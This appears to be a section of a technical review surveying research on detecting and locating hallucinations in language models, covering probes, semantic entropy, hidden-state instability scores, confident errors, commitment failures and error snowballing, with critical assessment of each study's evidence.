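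They also examined why the right token lost. The model's final scores determine the winner, so the relevant quantity is a margin:

margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

The margin is usually negative when the model fails. The researchers changed the final hidden state so that its support for the right token matched the median in the model's successful answers. This made the right token score highest in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. In a newer family of models, the edit worked less well on small models, correcting 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion.

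These figures come from the corrected version of the paper. An error in the earlier version distorted the final hidden states, and the researchers have withdrawn that version's claim that models fall into two types.

But a model wasn't close to giving the right answer just because the logit lens could decode it. Among failures with similar starting margins, Ruscio and Thompson found that the edit worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often when the logit lens could decode the right token, though the difference was clear in only five of the eight models. Even when the edit fixed the first token, only about 30% to 38% of the full answers were correct. The edit also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to detect or correct mistakes.

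### Flagging invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that flags invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, as a model generates text. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can score it immediately, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

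To create training data, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final digits are wrong. They trained a simple probe, and also a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model itself. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

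| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (based on token probability) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical results are the most encouraging because the training data included neither set of questions. The probes' advantage was smaller on short answers, and with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy slightly beat the simple probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. On long answers, a probe trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than one trained on long answers, regardless of how much short-answer data it was trained on.

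Claude's labels limit how far anyone can trust these figures. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The long-answer tests used the same labelling method as the training, so a probe could score higher by learning to reproduce Claude's labelling errors.

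It is also unclear whether these probes measure the writer's uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues ran each model's probe on text written by the other models, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A model reading another model's text has no access to the writer's hidden states, so the probe must be detecting something any reader could notice, such as a name that doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. This still helps find errors, but it is closer to another model's assessment of the text than to a measurement of the writer's uncertainty.

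The detector isn't yet reliable enough for a product. When it is set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported entities, it finds about 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. Stopping Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's score was too high, and replacing the answer with "I don't know", made the remaining answers more accurate. But reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct answers. Many errors also contain no invented entity. For example, "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Harbour Bridge" names a real architect and a real bridge, but he didn't design it.

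### Confident errors

The main objection to all these measures is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether the answer stays the same across samples and whether the model gives its tokens high probability. The table shows which signals should detect each type:

| | Answer changes between samples | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | "Drift": repeated sampling | "Entrenched": neither signal |
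| Low token probability | "Confabulation": both signals | "Knotted": token probability |

An entrenched error is one the model makes confidently, such as answering "Sydney" ten times out of ten with high probability. Chauhan argues that only a separate judge model can catch it, and only if the judge didn't learn the same mistake. Models can make such errors even when they have little information. Asked for the occupation of an obscure person, a model may repeatedly give a common answer such as "politician".

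Chauhan tested 15 scores on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six measured agreement between samples, five used token probabilities and four came from judge models. On the hardest test, 500 questions with no answer, the models gave confident fabrications 88% to 93% of the time, and nearly all the scores fell to about chance. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 had an AUROC below 0.5, the level of chance. The worst was the model's own estimate that its answer was true, which fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331. At 0.331, a fabrication was scored as more suspicious than an acceptable reply only about a third of the time, so reversing the score would have worked better.

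A probe trained on trivia, using Llama's final layer, also failed. Its AUROC was 0.72 on trivia but 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. Chauhan had compressed the model to save memory, but repeating the test without compression gave 0.43. Probes on layers 8 and 24 reached 0.63 and 0.61, though only the layer 8 result was still distinguishable from chance after correcting for testing four layers. The network may therefore still contain some information about the error, but this is weak evidence from one small model.

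The study shows that the scores failed, but its evidence for why is weaker. Chauhan attributes the failure to the models repeating the same fabrications, but the evidence for this is poor for GPT-4o and Gemini. The agreement score used to sort their answers counted only exact matches and was zero for every question, so it couldn't separate repeated answers from varied ones. The test had few acceptable replies to compare with the fabrications, only about 36 for Llama and 60 for Gemini, which makes the AUROCs imprecise. It also used questions with no answer, which are an extreme case.

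The results on ordinary trivia may matter more. The best score of each kind had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini. Chauhan attributes the drop to a larger share of stronger models' errors being entrenched. This is plausible, since a stronger model gets more of the easy questions right, and its remaining errors may mainly be ones it learned. Grading mistakes could also contribute, because they matter more when there are few real errors. Uncertainty scores still worked fairly well on a set of questions about specific people and things, many of them obscure, where the best reached 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for Gemini.

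### Were these measures meant to catch them?

The usual reply is that semantic entropy was designed to detect confabulation, so its failure on confident errors is expected. Farquhar and colleagues write that the method "does not guarantee factuality" and doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. On this view, the AUROC of 0.790 understates how well the method detects confabulation, because the test also included errors it wasn't designed to find.

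This is a good defence of the paper, but not of a product that presents low semantic entropy as a sign of truth. A low score means only that the model would probably give the same answer again, so a user can't tell from it whether the model has learned the fact or a popular mistake. The defence also doesn't cover probes trained on correctness, since their labels include every kind of error.

Chauhan recommends refusing unanswerable questions or sending them to a web search before computing any score. This requires recognising those questions first, and the model's confidence is a poor guide because the model answers most of them as if they were ordinary. The filter would also miss learned mistakes such as "Sydney", because the questions that produce them look answerable.

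## Measuring instability in outputs and internal representations

Semantic entropy measures one kind of inconsistency, the spread of a model's sampled answers over different meanings. Other scores extend the idea to reworded questions and to the network's hidden states. Most of them assume that a model is stable when it knows an answer and unstable when it is about to make a mistake. But researchers use "instability" for at least four different things:

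| What varies | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| the answer | replies to one question, repeated or reworded |
| hidden states across samples | the network's state at the end of several answers to one question |
| hidden states across layers | the network's state at one layer and at the next |
| sensitivity to disturbance | the network's state before and after a tiny change to the input |

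Anyone who can use a chatbot can test the first kind of stability, but testing the others requires access to the neural network itself. A model can be stable in one sense and unstable in another, so evidence about one kind doesn't automatically apply to the others.

### Rewording the question

In an example from OpenAI, an open model was asked the same question three times and gave three different dates: "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, although the model had been asked to answer only if it knew.

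Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, change the wording instead. They generate k rewordings of a question, answer each with greedy decoding and calculate

paraphrase consistency = answers that match the most common answer / k

If ten rewordings of the question about Australia's capital produce Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once, the consistency is 0.6. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same wording, so any disagreement comes from the rewording. The measure needs no reference answers, so it is easy to add to an existing benchmark.

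Flouro and Chadwick also reserve the word "hallucination" for this kind of variance. They call a stable wrong answer "incorrectness" and treat confident guessing as a failure of calibration. By their definition, a model that answers "Sydney" to all ten rewordings doesn't hallucinate, while the model that answers "Canberra" to six of them does. Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation at least requires the answer to be wrong.

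The distinction comes from a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose one model dates the opening of the Sydney Opera House to 1970, 1973 and 1976 on three attempts. The average is the correct year, 1973, so the model's bias is 0 and its variance is 6. A model that always answers 1966 has a variance of 0 but a squared bias of 49. The two faults may well need different remedies. However, the formula is for numbers and applies only loosely to names, since Sydney and Melbourne have no average. Reserving "hallucination" for variance would also exclude confident, repeated falsehoods, which many people call hallucinations.

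Flouro and Chadwick's own experiment shows why consistency can't be used as a measure of correctness. They compressed Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, by removing parameters in stages and training what remained to imitate a larger model. With 32% of the parameters removed, average consistency rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. But when they asked for the largest planet, the original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, while the compressed model answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times out of ten. Its consistency on this question had risen from 0.2 to 0.6. They conclude that developers should never optimise consistency alone.

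The evidence that compression improves consistency is also weak. In a second test, the same compression raised consistency on 50 arithmetic questions only from 0.30 to 0.32 and lowered it on 50 factual questions from 0.44 to 0.23. The formula counts matching responses, so differences in format can look like disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Results from such a small model may not apply to the models most people use. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since they work at SparseTech, whose research on this kind of compression has a patent pending.

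### Consistency on easy questions

Google DeepMind tested much stronger models on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts, some with images, for *Humanity's First Exam* and grouped them into families of four closely related tasks. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

The exam compares what a model can do at least once with what it does every time. The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and solved every family when given four attempts. But they passed only 85.8% of families on average when every attempt had to succeed. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, this requires 16 correct answers, four to each of the four prompts. These are some of the scores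 that the article gives:

| Model | Families with all 16 answers correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest model tested | 18.6% |

Astra's errors were concentrated in a small number of families. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, it would get all 16 right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16), but it did so in 92.4%. This looks more like weakness on particular tasks than random variation across all of them.

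The exam also measures something different from paraphrase consistency. The prompts in a family can change the objects or the layout, so their correct answers may differ, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer fails. Combining consistency with correctness is sensible because users need both, but a low score doesn't show how much of the failure is due to instability.

Most of the failures were errors in visual perception rather than invented facts. These errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. The selection of prompts exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because each family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's score.

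### Hidden states that scatter across samples

Two answers to the same question leave the network in two hidden states. If the model keeps changing its answer, those states should point in different directions. Chen and colleagues used this idea in 2024 for a score called EigenScore, part of a method named INSIDE. They sample several answers, take a hidden state from each and build a covariance matrix, a table of how the states vary together. The matrix's eigenvalues, written λ, show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. For K answers,

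EigenScore = (1/K) × Σ ln(λᵢ + 0.001)

The small constant prevents the logarithm of zero. A higher score means that the states spread out more.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, use a quantity that is easier to interpret. They put the hidden states side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, σ, which measure the matrix's strength in each direction. They then turn these into shares and take the entropy:

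pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

effective rank = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The result is a count of directions, and it can be fractional. The table works through an invented example with two hidden states, each of length 1. Their similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To keep the arithmetic short, the example omits the centring step in the covariance matrix, so each singular value is the square root of an eigenvalue.

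| Similarity | Eigenvalues | EigenScore | Shares for effective rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | −3.11 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | −0.51 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.00 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues interpret effective rank as the number of distinct meanings among the answers, but this shouldn't be taken literally. In the middle row, two states with a similarity of 0.8 have an effective rank of 1.75, even though they could easily come from two wordings of the same answer.

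The researchers sampled ten answers per question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token from the middle layer. These are the average AUROCs over four sets of questions:

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

Effective rank had the highest average for all three models, but it beat the runner-up by no more than 0.005. Semantic entropy did better on questions about supplied passages for two of the three. The models were already old, and the labels were too crude for differences of a few thousandths to mean much. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, so a full sentence containing the right name could be marked wrong if the reference was one word.

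The results show that hidden states can replace the separate judgement of meaning in semantic entropy with no apparent loss of accuracy, which saves time, but not that they contain much extra information about errors. Like semantic entropy, effective rank misses errors that the model repeats across its answers, since ten identical answers produce ten almost identical hidden states.

### Movement from layer to layer

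Layer drift needs only one answer. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, combine two measurements:

dispersion = average distance of the answer's tokens from their common centre, within a layer

drift = average distance between the centres of the key tokens at neighbouring layers

They calculate dispersion at every layer and average the results. The key tokens are the ones that receive the most attention from the last token of the answer. If their centre is at (0, 0) in one layer, (3, 4) in the next and (3, 10) in the one after, it moves by 5 and then by 6, so the drift, which is the average distance moved, is 5.5.

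Ding and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B solved school mathematics problems, its wrong answers had less drift and less dispersion than its correct ones, the opposite of what we would expect if instability indicated error. Low drift detected errors with an AUROC of 0.76 and low dispersion with 0.74. The researchers argue that good reasoning keeps refining the meaning of important tokens from layer to layer, while a hallucinated answer has a more uniform representation. This is plausible, but the scores might also depend on simpler features. For instance, a longer answer with more varied vocabulary could have more dispersed tokens whether or not it was right.

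The combined score puts the two measurements on the same scale and weights them equally. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 across models and tasks. The highest figure came from a reading test on which ordinary token entropy reached 0.93 with the same model. The combined score usually beat the seven methods that Ding and colleagues compared it with, but none of those methods samples several answers, as semantic entropy does, so the comparison doesn't show whether the combined score beats semantic entropy.

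This finding is compatible with the results for effective rank, because effective rank compares the final states of ten answers, while dispersion compares the tokens within one. A model could give ten different wrong answers, each with little variation among its tokens. But "unstable" is then misleading, since the same error would count as unstable by one measure and unusually stable by the other.

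### Hallucination as a basin

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, offer a theory of why a wrong answer might be stable. They compare hallucination to a ball rolling into a hollow, and the argument has four steps:

1. Feed the network about a thousand uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello", and average the hidden states at each layer. The average is the network's default state.
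2. Define a basin as every state within a certain distance of that default.
3. Suppose that inside the basin, each layer multiplies the distance to the default by at most some number below 1. If the number is 0.8, only about a third of the original distance remains after five layers.
4. A state that enters the basin is then trapped. It loses the details of the question, and the model produces fluent text that depends on its habits instead.

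The conclusion follows from the third step, but that step assumes most of what needs proving. Cherukuri and Varshney expect that step to hold only in some regions, when attention spreads almost evenly over the context. Another of their proofs doesn't work. They argue that factual answers rarely enter a basin because the answers' average distance from its centre is large, but a few very distant answers could produce a large average even if most were inside.

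The theory does make testable predictions. Questions with a single right answer should produce a tight cluster of hallucinated states, while summaries, which can be correct in countless ways, should not. Common misconceptions should form several basins that overlap with correct answers, because the model recalls both with confidence. For Llama 3.2 1B, factual states varied 4.6 times as much as hallucinated ones on one set of factual questions, but only 1.5 times as much on summaries. The next table gives the AUROC for telling the two apart by their distance from the centre of each group, at whichever layer worked best:

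| Model | Factual questions | Summaries | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | not tested | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | not tested | 0.94 |

The results for the four small models fit the theory, but the two larger ones show the opposite pattern, with misconceptions much easier to separate than factual questions. The larger models had only 1,000 examples per test, so their figures are less precise, but the reversal is too large for that to explain. A detector that works on factual questions in one model could be nearly useless on the same questions in another, and finding this out would require labelled examples from both.

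Some of the high scores are suspicious for another reason. On MuSiQue, a further set of factual questions, three of the small models reached a perfect 1.00 at the first or third layer, where the network has done little processing. This suggests that the detector picked up a superficial difference between the two groups of texts, such as their format.

Cherukuri and Varshney also tried to show that basins cause hallucination. They moved factual hidden states towards the centre of the hallucinated ones, and found that the probability of hallucination rose more than when they moved them in other directions. But they took this probability from a classifier trained to tell the same two groups of states apart. Moving a state towards the centre of one group will make such a classifier more likely to assign it to that group. A stronger test would count the false answers the altered model wrote.

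### Small disturbances and stable falsehoods

*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) directly tests whether confident errors are fragile. The term in the title comes from the study of feedback. Suppose a system repeatedly halves a number and adds 5. Starting from 0, the number moves to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and eventually settles at 10. It returns to 10 whenever it is disturbed, so if the true value is 12, the system is stable at the wrong answer.

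To look for the same pattern in language models, Okutomi adds a small amount of random noise to the numbers that represent the input and measures how far the hidden state moves:

sensitivity = size of the change in the hidden state / size of the change in the input

If a disturbance of 0.1 moves the hidden state by 1.5, the sensitivity is 1.5/0.1, or 15. As the disturbance shrinks towards zero, this ratio becomes a gradient. The full set of gradients, called the Jacobian, describes how every number in the hidden state responds to every number in the input, but calculating it for a large model takes a lot of computation. Okutomi instead averages the ratio over 40 random disturbances per question.

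The questions were short factual ones with yes-or-no answers. If confident errors were fragile, they should be clearly more sensitive than confident correct answers. The differences at the final layer were small:

| Model | Extra sensitivity of confident errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.2% | −2.8% to +7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | +6.1% | −1.0% to +13.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.4% | −5.9% to +6.9% |

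Okutomi treats differences within 10% as practically equivalent. By that standard, the two groups are equivalent for Llama and Qwen, while the DeepSeek result is inconclusive. Instructing the models to be self-critical lowered sensitivity in all three, but the effect was general rather than specific to wrong answers.

It is unclear whether the groups of confident right and wrong answers came from the three models in the table or from GPT-4.1 mini, which Okutomi used to collect the paper's main set of answers and confidence ratings. If they came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small difference between the groups would be unsurprising, because different models can make different mistakes.

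Random noise is also a limited test, because an error that is stable under noise can still change when the prompt is reworded. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, a typical random disturbance has only about 1.6% of its length along any one chosen direction. A wrong answer could therefore withstand nearly all random noise and still change with a small shift in a particular direction. Changing the prompt may cause such a shift, as it did for the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues studied.

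Okutomi proposes making a model check whether it has grounds for an answer before giving one. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer yes or no, it was wrong with at least 80% stated confidence on 21% of questions. A self-critical prompt that allowed abstention cut this to 6%, but the model then answered only 57% of the questions. A stricter prompt with several checks reduced confident errors to 1.5% on a held-out set. With that prompt, the model still answered half the questions, but only half of those answers were right, which is no better than chance. Raising the confidence threshold increased accuracy to 80%, but the model then answered only 13% of the questions.

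### Unchanged answers over changing representations

A model's hidden states can also change while its answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They shifted, cropped, resized and rotated images, or placed text on them, and checked both the answer and the final layer's hidden states.

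Hidden states have no natural unit of distance, so the researchers compared each movement with the typical distance between unrelated images. These are results for Qwen3-VL-2B on multiple-choice questions:

| Change to the image | Answers that changed | Movement, relative to unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Added text suggesting an answer | 19.2% | 77.7% |

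When text was added, about four in five answers stayed the same, even though the hidden states moved, on average, more than three quarters of the way to those of an unrelated image. Someone who checked only the answers would call the model stable in most of these cases.

However, the 77.7% figure, the most striking of several measurements, is not the most reliable. It comes from answers that the model wrote freely, so part of the movement reflects different wording. Wani and colleagues rely more on states recorded before the answer begins. Those states also moved most when text was added, but the effect was smaller. A label such as "Answer is X" also gives the model new information, so its hidden state should change even if the model rightly ignores the suggestion. Empty boxes in the same positions changed only 4.3% of answers.

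More accurate models were not necessarily more stable. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version (65.4% vs. 61.7%), but added text changed more of its answers (27.0% vs. 19.2%). Gemma 3 showed the same pattern between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

Wani and colleagues also recorded which answers were right before and after each change in these tests, which helps show whether instability means error. When they shifted the images, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right, so a change of answer was almost as likely to fix a mistake as to cause one. Their counts and the overall rate of change together imply that shifting altered about 4% of the answers that were originally right and roughly 10% of those that were originally wrong, including switches from one wrong answer to another. Instability was therefore a warning sign,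 since wrong answers changed more than twice as often. But about nine in ten wrong answers stayed the same after each shift, and a detector that relied on changes of answer would have missed them.

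## Locating when an answer goes wrong

Suppose two answers about the Sydney Opera House each make ten claims, three of which are unsupported. S marks a supported claim and U an unsupported one:

| | Claims 1 to 10 | First error | Errors after a supported claim | Errors after an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | S S S S S S S U U U | claim 8 | 1 in 7 | 2 in 2 |
| Answer D | U S S U S S S S U S | claim 1 | 2 in 6 | 0 in 3 |

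Answers C and D both have three errors and a claim precision of 70%, so neither measure distinguishes them. But someone who stopped reading Answer C after seven claims would have learned nothing false, while Answer D is wrong from its first claim. If claims 9 and 10 in Answer C build on a wrong date in claim 8, preventing that error might also have prevented the other two.

The onset is the first token or claim in an answer that the reference doesn't support. The commitment step is the generation step at which the model picks the token that fixes its answer. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", both fall on "Sydney", whereas a correct answer has a commitment step but no onset. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, writes the onset as

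θ = the smallest t for which token t is hallucinated

and sets θ to infinity if the answer has no hallucinated token. To measure clustering, researchers can use a relative risk:

relative risk = error rate after an unsupported claim / error rate after a supported claim

A relative risk of 1 means that errors are equally common after both kinds of claim. It is 7 for Answer C and 0 for Answer D. A single answer has too few pairs of claims to give a reliable estimate, so researchers pool thousands of pairs.

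The onset of an error depends on the reference used to check the answer. If the Opera House summary discussed earlier had given the right year, its first unfaithful claim would be the true one about Bennelong Point, while its first false claim would be the one about the copper roof. An omission has no onset. The idea also fits some systems badly, such as the diffusion language models that Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026) study in *TRE*. These models fill in tokens at many positions in parallel, so the first wrong token on the page may not be the first wrong token generated.

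### Probability on the right answer

Yeom and colleagues looked for errors that a model makes at the commitment step even though the right answer is within reach. They gave 3,000 short questions to each of nine instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions). These models answer immediately, so the commitment step is the first token. At that step the researchers calculated

right-answer probability = Σ p(token), over the first tokens of all accepted forms of the answer

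An error counts as a commitment failure if this sum is at least 0.2. Between 16% and 47% of errors qualified, and the share grew with model size.

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. For the first token of the answer, the model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", and the researchers put the total for all accepted forms at 0.501. Greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, which was "Mos" at 0.312, presumably the start of "Moscow". It produced the wrong answer because the right answer's probability was split between several forms. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have started with an accepted form about half the time.

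Few commitment failures look like this. The table compares the smallest and largest Llama models:

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,559 | 1,659 |
| Commitment failures | 401 (16%) | 780 (47%) |
| – first token matched the right answer | 317 | 610 |
| – first token didn't match | 84 | 170 |
| Correct answers with a right-answer probability of at least 0.2 | 403 | 1,288 |

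In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with a token that fits the right answer, but that token may just be a prefix that the right and wrong answers share. For example, if the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" may have been unrelated to Smith.

Grading errors may also explain some of these cases. A program marked an answer wrong if it matched none of the listed names, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would count as a commitment failure. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "George Washington Carver" when the right answer is George Washington. This is puzzling, because a program that looks for an accepted name anywhere in the reply would mark that answer correct.

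The last row of the table suggests that larger models go wrong less often when they know the answer, although Yeom and colleagues conclude that they "misfire more often on what they know". When the 1B model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2, it was wrong in 401 of 804 cases (50%), compared with 780 of 2,068 (38%) for the 70B model. For the Qwen models, the figure falls from 69% at 0.8 billion parameters to 43% at 72 billion. Commitment failures make up a larger share of a large model's errors partly because it makes fewer errors of other kinds.

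A probability of 0.2 is also a low threshold for saying that a model has the answer. The researchers found that right-answer probabilities were well calibrated overall, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 should usually be wrong.

In the clearest cases, which made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors, the first token didn't match any accepted form. The wrong token's average probability in these cases rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen to 0.57 in the largest, so the large model favoured another answer. Adding up the probabilities of different spellings before choosing an answer would have corrected only about 2% of these errors in the two largest instruction-tuned models. Probability split across spellings, as in the Saint Basil's example, therefore explains very little of what goes wrong in large models.

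The commitment step is also hard to find without knowing the answer. Entropy tends to rise there, but the highest-entropy token was the commitment step in only 20% of 500 full-sentence answers from a Qwen model.

### Swapping hidden states between answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) tests whether an answer can recover after its first token sends it the wrong way. It uses 61 prompts and 20 completions of each from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, the capital, and sometimes with Yangon.

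Akarlar reports that correct and hallucinated runs had identical next-token distributions before the first token and usually very different distributions right after it. The distributions start out identical because the runs use the same prompt. The later difference is weak evidence too, because a model that has just written "Naypyidaw" has a different context from one that has written "Yangon". Two correct answers with different wording would also diverge, and the paper doesn't compare such answers.

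Activation patching is a better test. Akarlar saved the hidden states from a correct run and a hallucinated run of the same prompt, copied one state into the other run at a single layer and step, and let the model continue. If the outcome changes more often than it would without the copy, that state has a causal effect. Each of the 28 layers had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts:

| State copied | Outcome counted | Best layer | Average over layers |
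|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state into a hallucinated run | correct answer | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Hallucinated state into a correct run | hallucinated answer | 87.5% | 68.5% |

Akarlar concludes that hallucination is easy to enter and hard to leave, like the basins that Cherukuri and Varshney describe. This asymmetry would be important if confirmed, but only the correction experiment has controls. Without any copying, 10.4% of new samples were correct, and copying a state from an unrelated prompt gave 12.5%. The average correction rate of 16.0% is only slightly higher. The 33.3% rate is the best of 28 results, and Akarlar did not adjust the statistics for selecting it.

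The corruption experiment has no baseline of its own. Akarlar compares its results with the 10.4% of ordinary samples that were correct, but the relevant figure is the share that were hallucinated. In the paper's full results, the 27 split prompts produced hallucinations in about 55% of ordinary samples. The rate may have been even higher on the eight prompts in the patching experiment, since so few new samples were correct. A fair baseline would restart correct runs from the same point, either unchanged or with a state copied from another correct run. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 68.5% the copying caused.

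The trials were also too few for fine comparisons. In different parts of the paper, Akarlar reports that copying a correct state at layer 20 and step 1 fixed 12.5%, 20.8% or 29.2% of hallucinated runs. Akarlar also reports that copying states at four steps in a row works better than copying one, but the evidence is a rise in the share fixed from 12.5% to 33.3%, most of which could be noise.

A further experiment tested whether the model's state at the end of the prompt already predicts hallucination. A probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with how often each prompt led to hallucination. But there was no significant correlation among prompts of the same type, such as those about invented theories and places. The probe seems mostly to detect the type of prompt, which is useful for a warning but doesn't locate the error.

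### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) give the best-known account of how one error leads to others. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

The researchers wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three types: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but the models answered immediately, with "Yes" or "No" as the first token in more than 95% of answers. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%.

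When the models answered wrongly, they then justified the answer with false claims. When asked about those claims in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models made such claims to stay consistent with the first word of their answer, even though they could recognise the claims as false. The claims are therefore errors made despite knowledge, caused by the model's own earlier text.

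The check included only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "No" to any such question would have scored well without recognising that the claims were false. Changing the order of the answer gives better evidence. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. Committing to an answer early therefore seems to have caused many of the errors. Reasoning first didn't eliminate snowballing, though, because an error in the reasoning could also start it.

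Both models are long out of date. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test on newer ones. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. They then named words one after another, and the model had to add each word's number to a running total. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total.

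Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier errors rose, even though the conversation stayed the same length. This is good causal evidence that errors in the context can produce more errors. Larger models still had the problem, but Qwen3 models that could reason before answering did not. The task involved sums, so the effect may differ for factual claims.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect with multiple-choice questions. When a conversation already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of them. With four options and one earlier mistake, about a third would repeat it by chance, and the share would be higher if the conversation contained several different mistakes. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, even an incorrect one.

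Models may not always be able to recover from unhelpful thoughts by reasoning further. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large models could identify irrelevant passages almost perfectly when asked to judge them, but struggled to recover when the same passages were inserted into their own reasoning.

### Errors later in long answers

*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports that errors became more common as captions went on, in 1,500 image captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture rose from 4.1% in the first claim to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. This rise would be expected if errors lead to more errors. But a caption probably begins with whatever is easiest to see, so later claims may be wrong more often because they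 are harder, whether or not an earlier claim was wrong.

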